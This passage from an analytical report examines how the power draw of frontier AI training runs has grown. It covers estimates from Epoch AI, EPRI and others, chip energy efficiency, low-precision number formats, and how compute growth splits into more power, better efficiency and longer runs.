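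This approach does not require knowing which machine trained which model, or for how long. But Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. They had owner-reported power figures for only 15% of the systems and estimated the rest from chip ratings, much as Epoch AI does for training runs. Three of the four authors are affiliated with Epoch AI, so this second measurement uses different data but is not fully independent.

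The sample also includes government and university machines built for science, which probably lowers the growth rate. The computing speed of leading company-owned systems grew 2.7x a year, compared with 1.9x for publicly owned ones. If efficiency improved by the same 1.33x a year in both groups, the power of the company systems grew about 2.0x a year. That is closer to the 2.1x and 2.2x for training runs, and the remaining difference is well within the uncertainty in these figures.

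### A forecast from 2024

In their study of training costs, which used data up to the end of 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimated that the power needed to train top-ten models grew 2.2x a year. The highest figure in their data was about 35 MW, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Extending the trend from there, they projected that a single run would draw 1 GW in 2028. In their summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), they more cautiously expected AI supercomputers to need gigawatt-scale power by 2029.

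Grok 3 is an early test of that extrapolation. At 2.2x a year, 35 MW in December 2023 would grow to about 90 MW by February 2025, somewhat below the 110 to 150 MW that Epoch AI and EPRI estimate for Grok 3.

The forecast's starting point was less certain than its growth rate. Epoch AI's table now lists Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 18 MW, about half the earlier figure, probably mostly because of different assumptions about Google's chips and servers. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI also revised its power formula in May 2025, but that revision concerned models that predate modern data centers. With a starting point of 18 MW and the same growth rate, the forecast for the 1 GW run moves back about ten months, to early 2029, and the forecast for February 2025 is only 46 MW. The forecast for Grok 3 may have been close partly because the Gemini estimate was too high.

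| Study | Sample | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | top 10 models | 2015–2023 | 2.2x | 1.9–2.6 |
| Epoch AI | top 10 models | 2010–2025 | 2.1x | 1.9–2.2 |
| EPRI | top 5 models | 2012–2025 | 2.2x | not given |
| Pilz and colleagues | top 10 supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.0x | 1.6–2.2 |
| Epoch AI | top 10 supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 1.9x | 1.7–2.1 |

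### Missing runs and doubtful figures

Epoch AI lists a model's power draw only when it knows the type and number of chips, so its table has just ten frontier runs from March 2023 onward: GPT-4, Falcon-180B, Amazon Titan, Inflection-2, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, MegaScale, Nemotron-4 340B, Llama 3.1 405B, Grok 3 and a preview of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. OpenAI and Google have one model each, and Anthropic has none.

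If the missing runs were larger than the documented ones, the line is too low. If developers have also become more secretive over time, the missing runs would be mostly recent, and the estimated growth rate is too low as well. However, undisclosed runs are not necessarily large, so the size of this bias is unknown.

Some of the available chip counts are guesses, including GPT-4's. If the estimate of GPT-4's power were off by up to a factor of two in either direction, the growth from GPT-4 to Grok 3 could be anywhere from 1.7x to 3.6x a year. A regression is much less sensitive to one bad figure because it uses dozens of models from more than a decade.

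Errors that change steadily over time could still bias a regression. Epoch AI applies the server overhead of an H100 system, 1.82, to nearly all hardware, while the other systems it checked ranged from 1.3 to 2.5. Even if the true overhead had climbed from 1.3 to 2.5 over 15 years, the measured growth rate would be only about 4% too low, and the true rate would be 2.2x a year instead of 2.1x.

At least one entry is also implausible. The table lists a version of Nvidia's Megatron-LM with 1.2 billion parameters, published in September 2019, at 1.1 × 10²² FLOP and 570 W. That is about the power of a single V100, the leading Nvidia chip of the time. One V100 would need 2.8 years to do that much computation at its full rated speed, and more than nine years at a realistic utilization. The power figure probably belongs to a single-chip test. The point is far below the line and adds to the scatter,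 but it has little effect on the slope because it lies near the middle of the period.

A more basic problem is that both regressions on models select by compute rather than power, and the two can differ widely. AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that taught itself chess and Go, used only 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 2017, too little to make it a frontier model. Yet it drew an estimated 2.7 MW, more than any other model in the table until GPT-3. Google's GLaM, from 2021, used slightly more compute than GPT-3 but drew only 0.33 MW, a fifteenth of GPT-3's power.

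Growth rates calculated from record runs depend strongly on whether the record is for training compute or power. When Google's PaLM appeared in April 2022, it had more training compute than any earlier model in the table, but it drew 2.0 MW, less than half as much as GPT-3. Power grew 4.0x a year from PaLM to Grok 3, but only 1.7x a year from AlphaZero, a record holder in power, to Grok 3. The regressions avoid most of this problem by averaging over many models, but they describe the group rather than the record.

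### The record since Grok 3

Grok 4 probably drew at least as much power as Grok 3, but Epoch AI's table has no power figure for it because its chip count is unknown. The growth rate depends heavily on where the true figure lies in the range of 150 to 300 MW given earlier. From EPRI's 22 MW for GPT-4 to Grok 4's release in July 2025, power draw grew 2.3x a year if the figure is 150 MW and 3.1x a year if it is 300 MW.

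EPRI judged in August 2025 that no model released by then was likely to have needed substantially more power than Grok 3 or Grok 4. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table has no power figures for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

More recent versions of the dataset have not filled the gap. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* charts the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database month by month. In August 2026 the record was still just over 100 MW, about twenty times GPT-3's draw. EPRI's line would have reached about 290 MW by then. Poleg describes Epoch AI's estimates as average draw, but they are peaks, because Epoch AI calculates them from the chips' rated power.

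The record may be flat because developers stopped disclosing their hardware, because the largest runs stopped growing, or some of both. Epoch AI reports that the power capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so developers have had room for larger runs. But *Power & grid demand*, a dashboard that republishes Epoch AI's compute estimates, lists GPT-5 at about a sixth of GPT-4.5's training compute, which suggests that a developer's newest flagship does not always need a larger run than the last. Without chip counts for the runs of late 2025 and 2026, the measured trend effectively ends with Grok 3.

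## Energy efficiency: how much computing a watt buys

Training compute has grown much faster than power draw, partly because each generation of chips does more computing per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Chips that performed twice as many operations per joule could complete the same run in the same time on half the power.

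### Where the gains come from

A chip computes by switching transistors, and each switch moves a little electric charge whose energy ends up as heat. Smaller transistors hold less charge. The power a transistor uses is proportional to the square of its width, so halving the width saves three-quarters of the power (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*). Lower voltage also helps, because the energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to the square of the voltage. But chips already run at about 0.7 volts, and an industry roadmap projects a drop only to about 0.6, which would save roughly a quarter of that energy.

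Wires have improved much less than transistors. Ho and colleagues found that the charge a chip's wires hold, per centimeter and per volt, stayed about the same from 2007 to 2022. Moving data now often takes more energy than computing with it, as their illustrative figures show:

| Task | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation | about 0.15 picojoules |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 0.6 picojoules |
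| Reading one bit from main memory | about 5 picojoules |
| Sending one bit off the chip | 1–10 picojoules |

At these rates, reading a single 16-bit number from memory takes 80 picojoules, as much energy as 500 operations take. Designers therefore try to use each number many times once it is on the chip. They also mount memory in the same package as the processor, because a shorter wire takes less energy to charge.

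Specialized matrix units, such as Nvidia's tensor cores, also save energy because they do a whole block of multiplications and additions on one instruction, while a general-purpose processor needs control circuits to direct each operation. The H100 still has overhead to remove. Ho and colleagues estimate that it has about ten times as many transistors per 16-bit operation as a bare multiplication circuit would need.

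Lower-precision numbers need smaller circuits. A simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so it takes about 300 transistors for 4-bit numbers and 4,800 for 16-bit ones. Shorter numbers also mean less data to move. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, reports that matrix units and 16-bit numbers together made chips about 8 times as fast, on average, as they were with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and made the H100 15 times as fast.

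### How fast efficiency has improved

The measured rate of improvement depends on which chips researchers include.

| Sample | Gain per year | Interval | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine leading AI chips | 40% | 30–60% | 5.4-fold |
| 47 machine learning chips, 2010–2023 | 26% | 23–29% | 3.2-fold |
| Computers, 1950–2000 | 55% | not given | 9-fold |
| Computers since 2000 | 30% | not given | 3.8-fold |

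EPRI calculated the 40% figure from nine widely used AI chips. Hobbhahn and colleagues calculated the 26% figure from the 43 of their 47 chips for which they had the necessary data, finding that efficiency doubled every 3.0 years. In a separate set of nearly 2,000 general-purpose GPUs, they found that efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, or grew about 29% a year.

The last two rows of the table describe Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey. Computing per joule doubled every 1.57 years until 2000 and has doubled every 2.6 years since. The earlier rate had held for half a century before it fell by about 40%, which is a reason to be cautious about extending any of these trends far into the future.

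For frontier training, the nine-chip sample is the better guide, because developers of the largest models buy the leading AI chips and do most of the computation in matrix units, with 16-bit or shorter numbers. The 47-chip trend is for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and includes many chips that no frontier developer would choose. However, nine chips are too few to establish a rate precisely, and part of the 40% may reflect a one-time gain from the arrival of matrix units. EPRI estimates that the efficiency of whole AI supercomputers improves by 1.33x a year, which is between the two chip trends.

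### From the H100 to the B200

Nvidia's change from the H100 to the B200 shows how the calculation works for a single generation. The B200 has a TDP of 1,000 W, which is 1.43 times the H100's 700 W, and it computes 2.27 times as fast:

2.27 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 1.59

The B200 therefore does about 59% more computing per joule than the H100. EPRI gives 62%, slightly more than its inputs imply. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in late 2022 and the B200 in late 2024, so the gain is about 26% a year, or 27% with EPRI's figure. Both rates are below the 30–60% interval for leading chips.

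Google's chips improved faster over a similar period. The TPU v6 (Trillium) is 67% more efficient than the TPU v5e, which became available 13 months earlier, a gain of about 60% a year. EPRI concludes that the latest chips do not support either trend, 26% or 40%, over the other.

The B200's efficiency gain over the H100 is larger when the comparison covers the whole cluster. Each chip is 2.27 times as fast but needs only 16–20% more IT power, up from about 1,500 W in an H100 cluster to 1,740–1,800 W in GB200 systems. By this measure, efficiency nearly doubled in two years, a gain of 37–40% a year. Much of the improvement came from using less power outside the GPUs, which TDP comparisons leave out.

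Nvidia has also advertised a 25-fold efficiency gain for the B200, but only for certain kinds of inference (running a finished model). For training, EPRI recommends comparing peak speeds, because developers already optimize large training runs heavily.

### Newer chips and Huawei's Ascend

Google's Ironwood TPU delivers about twice Trillium's performance per watt and 2.8 times the H100's, according to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*. Ironwood became generally available in late 2025, about three years after the H100 began shipping, so the gain over the H100 works out to about 41% a year.

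Google introduced its next generation of TPUs in April 2026, with the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* reports Google's claim that both double Ironwood's performance per watt. Some or all of that gain may come from a change of number format. StorageReview puts a group of 9,600 TPU 8t chips at 121 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, nearly three times the speed of an Ironwood group. Per chip, the speed rose 2.7-fold, but the TPU 8t figure is for 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood does not support, while Ironwood's is for 8-bit. If the TPU 8t is twice as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit format, each chip is only about 1.4 times as fast as Ironwood in 8-bit. If Google compared efficiency in the same way, the doubling could come entirely from the shorter format.

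Nvidia has also concentrated on 4-bit arithmetic. Its GB200 chips multiply matrices four times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and its newer GB300 chips do so six times as fast, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report by the company's researchers. Both chips are twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

Power per chip alone is a poor measure of efficiency. Amazon's Project Rainier data center in Indiana was to start with 400,000 Trainium 2 chips and 450 MW, according to EPRI. That is 1,125 W per chip, well below the H100's 1,500 W, but the Trainium 2 is also slower.

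Chinese developers use Huawei's Ascend chips in place of Nvidia's. Even the best Ascend chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's, so the same training run needs more power. A run that needs 100 MW on one type of chip would need 200 MW on a type half as efficient, assuming the same duration, utilization and overheads.

Comparisons of computing capacity can therefore understate how much electricity a site with Ascend chips uses. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists Ben Cottier's November 2026 estimate that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. If the Ascend chips were half as efficient as the chips in Colossus 2, Horinger would need about 14% as much power as Colossus 2.

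### Number formats

Switching to a shorter number format raises efficiency once, on top of the steady improvement in chips. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and digits that set its precision. Nvidia's 4-bit format has so few bits for the exponent and digits that the only sizes it can represent are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Training software compensates by giving each block of 16 numbers its own scale factor, which stretches or shrinks the block to fit the format's range.

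EPRI adds a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training to its estimate of future efficiency. It first averages the 26% and 40% trends to get 33% a year. It then assumes that the switch doubles efficiency and spreads the doubling over five years:

1.33 × 2^(1/5) ≈ 1.53

EPRI rounds this down to 52% a year. Over five years, efficiency grows about fourfold at 33% and eightfold at 52%. EPRI describes the two rates as plausible scenarios, not as limits, and uses both in its forecast of power demand.

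A full doubling is unlikely in practice, because only part of the computation uses the shorter format. *Delta-Matching* (2026) cites a speedup of about 1.7 for 8-bit matrix multiplication on chips of the H100's generation, and notes that higher-precision operations limit the overall gain. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small model trained on consumer graphics cards, with 8-bit operations making up 72% of the computation. If that part took 72% of the time and ran twice as fast, the whole run would be 1.56 times as fast, but the measured speedup was 1.36.

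If large runs got the same 1.36-fold gain at unchanged power, the switch, spread over five years, would raise the 33% to only 41% a year. Larger models on data center chips may gain more, but reaching 52% requires the full theoretical gain.

The 4-bit results are even further from the theoretical maximum. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that training a small model in 4-bit was only about 20% faster overall than in 16-bit, even though the chips are rated at least four times as fast for 4-bit arithmetic. The developers used 4-bit numbers only as inputs to certain matrix multiplications and kept the model's parameters in 16-bit or 32-bit format.

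### Adoption of 8-bit and 4-bit training

AI developers took several years to adopt new numeric formats in the past. In *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), Epoch AI identified the training format of 272 notable models. Two 16-bit formats each reached about half of new models by the third year and became the default within five. If 8-bit training follows that pattern, it would become standard around 2028. Frontier developers could switch sooner, since the models that used past formats early tended to be among the largest of their year. But many recent high-profile models are missing from the sample because their developers did not disclose the format.

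By 2026, 8-bit training was well established but not universal. DeepSeek-V3 was the first successful use of its type of 8-bit training at 671 billion parameters, according to *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026). Ling-1T, another large Chinese model, also used 8-bit training. In 2025, Nvidia's researchers described 8-bit training as "now widely adopted". Yet *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), on Nvidia's training software, calls a 16-bit format standard practice and 8-bit a more aggressive step. The two descriptions are compatible because "8-bit" runs mix formats. DeepSeek-V3, for example, used higher precision for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another.

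EPRI's calculation depends on when developers get the efficiency gain from switching to 8-bit numbers. If a developer's largest run in 2025 already used them, it could get another such gain by 2030 only by moving to 4-bit.

Nvidia has made the most visible progress with 4-bit training. In 2025 its researchers trained a 4-bit model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with an 8-bit version. The 4-bit model's loss, a measure of prediction error, was less than 1% higher for most of training and slightly more than 1.5% higher near the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model scored 62.62%.

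Two larger models followed in 2026. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports stable 4-bit training on up to 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token, trained on 20 trillion tokens. To estimate how much accuracy 4-bit training lost, Nvidia's researchers switched to 16-bit at three points and continued for 74 billion tokens. The loss differed by less than 0.4% on average. Assuming six operations per active parameter per token, the main run took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little over 1% of the compute of Grok 4. Public evidence therefore supports 4-bit training at large scale, but not at the scale of the largest runs.

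The remaining difficulty is stability. Training makes many tiny adjustments to a model, and a 4-bit format rounds some of them to zero. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared several 4-bit methods on models of 8 billion and 30 billion parameters. When they used 4-bit numbers in every eligible layer of the smaller model, training became unstable after 300 billion tokens. Keeping the last 15% of the network in 16-bit format prevented this. They found that weaker methods often looked better at first, and that the ranking settled only well after 150 billion tokens. A developer therefore cannot rely on a short trial before committing a frontier run to 4-bit.

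### Cooling, servers and utilization

Better chips and shorter number formats account for most of the expected gains because other ways to save power are limited. The average PUE of data centers fell from 2.2 in 2010 to 1.55 in 2022, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by EPRI, and modern AI data centers are at 1.1 to 1.3. Eliminating cooling and all other building load would save only 9% of the power at a PUE of 1.1 and 23% at 1.3.

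Servers have more room for improvement. The equipment around the AI chips roughly doubles the power draw, so eliminating all of it would at most double efficiency, a gain equal to two to three years of ordinary progress in chips. EPRI leaves this gain out of its forecast because it found no clear evidence that the overhead would shrink. The GB200 figures above suggest that the overhead has begun to shrink, since IT power fell from about 2.1 times GPU power for the H100 to about 1.7 times for the GB200.

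Higher utilization would let a developer finish the same run with fewer chips. Going from the typical 30–40% to perfect utilization would cut the number of chips by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3, though no real run could achieve that. EPRI found no statistically significant trend in utilization over time. Some developers may be below the typical range. Epoch AI assumes 15–35% for pretraining in its analysis of spending at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

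Utilization is also harder to raise because larger clusters spend more time exchanging data and memory has not kept up with processors. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, the computing speed of machine learning chips doubled every 2.3 years, but the speed at which they can read from memory doubled only about every four years.

### The physical ceiling

Physics limits how far conventional chips can improve. Ho and colleagues estimated the minimum energy per operation as the sum of two parts, one for transistors and one for wires:

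Energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per meter × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

One estimate of the limit on chips' energy efficiency used a range for each of its inputs, such as 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation and 0.1 to 0.6 volts, and sampled many combinations. The central result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. If a 16-bit operation needs 16 times as much energy, the limit for 16-bit arithmetic is about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, or 207 times the efficiency of the H100.

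The estimate is rough because several of the ranges span a factor of ten or more. EPRI summarizes the result as a possible improvement of 50 to 1,000 times. If efficiency improves 40% a year from the H100's release in late 2022, chips would reach the 50-fold limit around 2034 and the 207-fold limit around 2038. At 26% a year, they would reach them around 2039 and 2045. All of these dates are after 2030, but progress could slow well before chips reach either limit.

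The ceiling also assumes that nearly all the energy stored in a transistor or wire becomes heat each time it switches. Reversible circuits, which recover some of that energy, could in principle exceed the ceiling, but they would require substantially redesigning today's chips.

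## How growth in compute divides into more chips, better efficiency and longer runs

Since 2018, the training compute of frontier models has grown about fourfold a year, while the power draw of the largest runs has grown only a little more than twofold a year. Better hardware and longer runs account for the difference. The formula for training compute shows how much each contributed.

### The growth identity

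Solving the compute method's formula for training compute gives:

Training compute = power draw × energy efficiency × utilization × duration

The equation holds for every run, so it also holds for growth from one year to the next. If utilization stays constant, it drops out:

Growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in duration × growth in efficiency)

EPRI applies this with compute growing 4x a year, durations growing 26% and chips becoming 40% more efficient, the higher of the two chip trends in the previous section:

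4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) ≈ 2.27

The calculated growth in power is close to the 2.2x a year that EPRI measured directly. Over five years at these rates, compute grows 1,024-fold, power 60-fold, efficiency 5.4-fold and training duration 3.2-fold. The 40% annual efficiency gain is for chips alone, so the calculation also assumes that servers, networks and cooling take a constant share of the power.

Utilization may have risen slightly. Epoch AI found that it grew about 1.1x a year among 22 models with usable estimates, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 1.2. Including that growth would lower the calculated growth in power to 2.06x a year. This could not continue for long, because utilization that starts at 35% and grows 10% a year reaches 100% in 11 years.

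### The historical rates

The growth rate of compute is fairly well established. Epoch AI puts it at 4.17x a year for top-ten models since 2018. The earlier analysis that EPRI relies on gives 4.2x, with a 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.9. Epoch AI reports 4.4x a year since 2010 for notable models in general.

Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that compute grew faster before 2018 because developers could easily enlarge small GPU clusters, while runs beyond about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Its trend excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing programs whose heavy compute use would have distorted the estimated growth rates both before and after their release.

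The growth rate of training duration is much less certain. EPRI gives 26% a year for notable models since 2010. Epoch AI estimates 53% a year for top-ten models since 2018, a figure EPRI rounds to 50%. For top-five language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates 40% a year, with a 90% interval of 30% to 50%, based on 38 models.

EPRI's calculation therefore combines compute growth for frontier models with duration growth for a much broader group, as EPRI acknowledges. Using matching samples changes the answer:

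- **Frontier models:** 4.17 ÷ (1.53 × 1.4) ≈ 1.95x a year. The measured growth in power for the top ten is 2.1x.
- **Notable models:** 4.6 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) ≈ 2.61x a year, using EPRI's compute growth for this group. The measured growth in power is only 1.8x.

The frontier figures agree reasonably well. They would match exactly if efficiency improved by 30% a year instead of 40%, and a 30% gain is within the range of measured chip trends. The figures for notable models do not agree, and one likely reason is that power estimates exist only for models with known chip counts, while the compute trend covers many more. The close match between 2.27x and 2.2x is therefore partly luck.

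If compute grows 4.2x a year and runs get 1.4x longer, clusters must become 3.0x faster each year. Pilz and colleagues measured the same growth rate in the speed of the largest company-owned supercomputers, counting each system's fastest number format.

### Shares of the growth

Growth factors multiply, so they cannot simply be added up to find what share of the total each one contributed. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

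log 4 = log 2.27 + log 1.40 + log 1.26

Dividing each term on the right by log 4 gives its share of the growth in compute. More power accounts for about 59%, better efficiency for 24% and longer runs for 17%. If durations grow 50% a year, the share from longer runs rises to 29% and the share from more power falls to 46%.

| Growth in duration | Growth in efficiency | Resulting growth in power | Share from power | Share from efficiency | Share from duration |
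|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a year | 40% a year | 2.27x | 59% | 24% | 17% |
| 40% a year | 40% a year | 2.04x | 51% | 24% | 24% |
| 50% a year | 40% a year | 1.90x | 46% | 24% | 29% |
| 15% a year | 58% a year | 2.21x | 57% | 33% | 10% |

All four rows assume that compute grows 4x a year, and some don't add up to 100% because of rounding. The last row comes from Epoch AI, which estimates that over ten years hardware became 12 times as efficient, shorter number formats brought another eightfold gain in efficiency, and runs became four times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed for a given amount of compute 384-fold, or about 1.8x a year. In this row, shorter number formats account for 15% of the growth in compute and other efficiency improvements for 18%.

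A fourfold increase in run length over ten years is only 15% a year. At EPRI's 26% a year, runs would have become ten times as long. Longer runs could therefore account for anywhere from a tenth to almost a third of the growth in compute, but more power contributes the most in every case.

### More chips or more power per chip

The growth in power can itself be split in two:

Power draw = number of chips × power per chip

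Frontier training runs use many more chips than they did in 2016. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares a Google model trained on 800 GPUs in 2016 with Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 16,384 H100s in 2024, a growth rate of about 1.5x a year. If the comparison ends instead with Grok 3, which used 80,000 to 100,000 chips, the rate is about 1.8x. For top-ten models since 2018, Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips grew 1.69x a year and the speed of each chip grew 1.41x.

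Epoch AI attributes the growth in power to the use of more GPUs, and estimates that the power draw of each GPU rises by only a few percent a year. This is consistent with its estimates that chips become 41% faster and 40% more efficient each year, which together imply that power per chip stays nearly the same (1.41 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 1.01).

Pilz and colleagues' figures imply a much larger rise in power per chip. In leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, total power grew 2.0x a year and the number of chips 1.6x, so power per chip must have grown about 1.25x a year. Dividing their growth in speed per chip (1.6x) by their growth in efficiency (1.34x) gives a slightly lower estimate of 1.19x. Power per chip rose about 21% a year between Summit in 2019 (13 MW for 27,648 chips, or 470 W each) and Colossus in 2025 (300 MW for 200,000 chips, or 1,500 W each), which fits this range.

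The two accounts probably differ because they cover different periods. In Epoch AI's table, the image-recognition model VGG16, trained on four GPUs in 2014, drew 1.9 kW, or 475 W per GPU. GPT-3's listed power in 2020 works out to 480 W for each of an estimated 10,000 V100s, and Llama 3.1's to about 1,340 W per H100. Power per GPU was flat for almost six years and then grew about 28% a year. Google's TPUs also lower the average, since those used to train PaLM in 2022 drew only about 325 W each by the same method. A trend fitted to all chips since 2010 could easily rise by just a few percent a year, but that rate is too low for the chips that frontier developers have bought since 2020.

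By Pilz and colleagues' figures, about two-thirds of the growth in power since 2019 came from more chips and one-third from more power per chip. This split is approximate, because their 90% intervals (1.5 to 1.8 for the growth in chips and 1.6 to 2.2 for the growth in power) are also consistent with a much smaller rise per chip. The split between individual runs can also differ sharply from the average. From GPT-3 to Llama 3.1, listed power rose 4.6-fold while the estimated number of chips rose only 1.6-fold, so most of the increase came from more power per chip. From Llama 3.1 to Grok 3, both trained on H100s, all of the increase came from more chips.

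GPU power ratings have continued to climb since the H100's 700 W and the B200's 1,000 W. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*, Nvidia has raised the planned rating of its next GPU, Rubin, from 1,800 W to 2,300 W. From the H100 in late 2022 to Rubin in 2026, ratings rise by roughly 35% a year.

Some of this increase comes from putting more silicon in what manufacturers count as one chip. The H100 contains one large piece of silicon, while the B200 and Rubin each combine two in a single package. The rated power per piece is 700 W for the H100, 500 W for the B200 and 1,150 W for Rubin. Total IT power per GPU also rose only 16–20% from H100 clusters to GB200 systems, much less than TDP did.

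Comparing estimates that include different overheads can overstate the rise in power per chip. Epoch AI's estimate for all AI chips sold multiplies rated power by 2.5, which gives 2,500 W for a B200. That is 81% more than the figure for an H100 in Epoch's model database, although the B200's rated power is only 43% higher.

With Rubin, the number of chips becomes a poor guide to a run's power draw. If the server and network overheads for GB200 systems also apply to Rubin, each GPU will account for about 4,000 W of IT power. A cluster of 100,000 Rubin GPUs would need about 400 MW, compared with 150 MW for the same number of H100s.

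### GPT-3 and PaLM

Trends can hide large differences between individual runs. In Epoch AI's table, PaLM used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3 but drew only 42% as much power, so the product of efficiency, duration and utilization must have been about 19 times as high.

Google trained PaLM on 6,144 TPU v4 chips for 1,200 hours and on half as many for another 336 hours, according to its paper on the model. That equals about 57 days on all 6,144 chips. OpenAI did not disclose how many chips it used to train GPT-3, but Google researchers later estimated that the run used 10,000 V100s for 14.8 days. A V100 is rated at 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI, and a TPU v4 at 275 trillion.

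| Factor | GPT-3 | PaLM | PaLM relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | 4.8 MW | 2.0 MW | 0.42 |
| Rated efficiency, including overheads | 0.26 trillion FLOP per joule | 0.84 trillion FLOP per joule | 3.2 |
| Duration | 14.8 days | 57 days | 3.9 |
| Utilization | 19% | 30% | 1.5 |
| **Training compute** | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8.1 |

The longer run contributed most to the growth in compute. Efficiency contributed almost as much, because each TPU was 2.2 times as fast as a V100 and drew about a third less power. Google also used about 40% fewer chips. Although PaLM drew less power than GPT-3, it would have used more energy at full draw for the durations in the table, about 2.7 GWh compared with about 1.7 GWh.

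PaLM's 30% utilization includes downtime and repeated work. Google reports 46% for periods when training ran normally. Both utilization figures in the table are calculated from the other entries, so the factors would multiply to the right total even if some inputs were wrong.

The least certain input is the number of V100s. OpenAI said only that it used part of a cluster supplied by Microsoft, while the estimate of 10,000 is the size of the whole cluster. If GPT-3 had trained on 5,000 chips for twice as long, it would have drawn 2.4 MW. PaLM's power would then have been 83% of GPT-3's and its run only 1.9 times as long, while the figures for efficiency, utilization and energy would stay the same. Much of the apparent fall in power between the two models could come from overestimating GPT-3's chip count.

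### What the identity cannot show

The shares describe what happened, not what would have happened if chips had improved more slowly. If efficiency had not improved at all for five years while durations still grew 26% a year, the identity would have been consistent with either of two outcomes. Developers might have kept compute growing at the same rate, in which case power would have grown 3.17x a year, or about 320-fold over the five years instead of 60-fold. Or they might have bought only as much power as they actually did, in which case compute would have grown 2.86x a year, or about 190-fold instead of 1,024-fold.

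Whether better chips reduce the power used for training depends on what limits developers. If they aim for a certain amount of compute, better chips reduce the power they need. EPRI gives some support for this view. Growth in compute has been stable through many changes in the industry, and a larger run also needs a larger model, more training data and preliminary experiments, which would still take time to prepare if chips suddenly improved.

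If money is the limit, efficiency has less effect on power. A fixed budget buys a certain number of chips, so total power depends on the price and wattage of each chip. A chip that computes twice as fast for the same price and wattage doubles the compute and leaves the power unchanged. Spending has clearly been important. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that AI development budgets have grown 2–3x a year, and Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading supercomputers grew 1.9x a year, almost as fast as their power. They also describe a cycle in which better systems attract users and investment, which pay for still larger systems. More efficient chips could speed up that cycle and so raise total power, which economists call a rebound effect.

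If the power supply is the limit, developers will probably use any gain in efficiency to do more computing at the same site. Nvidia now advertises how much computing its products can do with a given amount of power. According to the company's announcement, its Vera Rubin NVL72 system produces about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as its Grace Blackwell predecessor, though this figure is for running models, not training them. Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*, interprets the announcement as treating electricity as the scarce resource. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* likewise describes a way to get more computing from a fixed power budget. A data center that installs such products may still draw all the power available to it.

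The same problem affects duration. EPRI notes that if runs stopped getting longer, developers could enlarge their clusters faster or accept slower growth in compute. Dividing 4 by a smaller growth factor for duration gives the growth in power only if they enlarge their clusters faster.

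## The power of a run and the power of a data center

Developers can hide the size of a training run more easily than they can hide a data center. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of large AI data centers from sources such as building registrations, air-permit records and company announcements. Because nobody has published chip counts for the largest runs since Grok 3, the capacity of the largest site is often used as a proxy for the power of the largest run.

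Using a data center's power to estimate a training run's power worked reasonably well for Grok 3, which used most or all of xAI's Colossus 1 site as it stood in September 2024. The two quantities are also related, since Epoch AI notes that larger single sites make it easier to train more capable models. But by late 2026, the largest site had about 1 GW of IT capacity, and Anthropic's disclosures about its own runs suggest that most of them needed a small fraction of that.

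### The record for a single site

The record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the record for computing capacity has grown faster. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total rated speed with 8-bit numbers.

| Date | Most IT power | Power | Most computing capacity | H100 equivalents |
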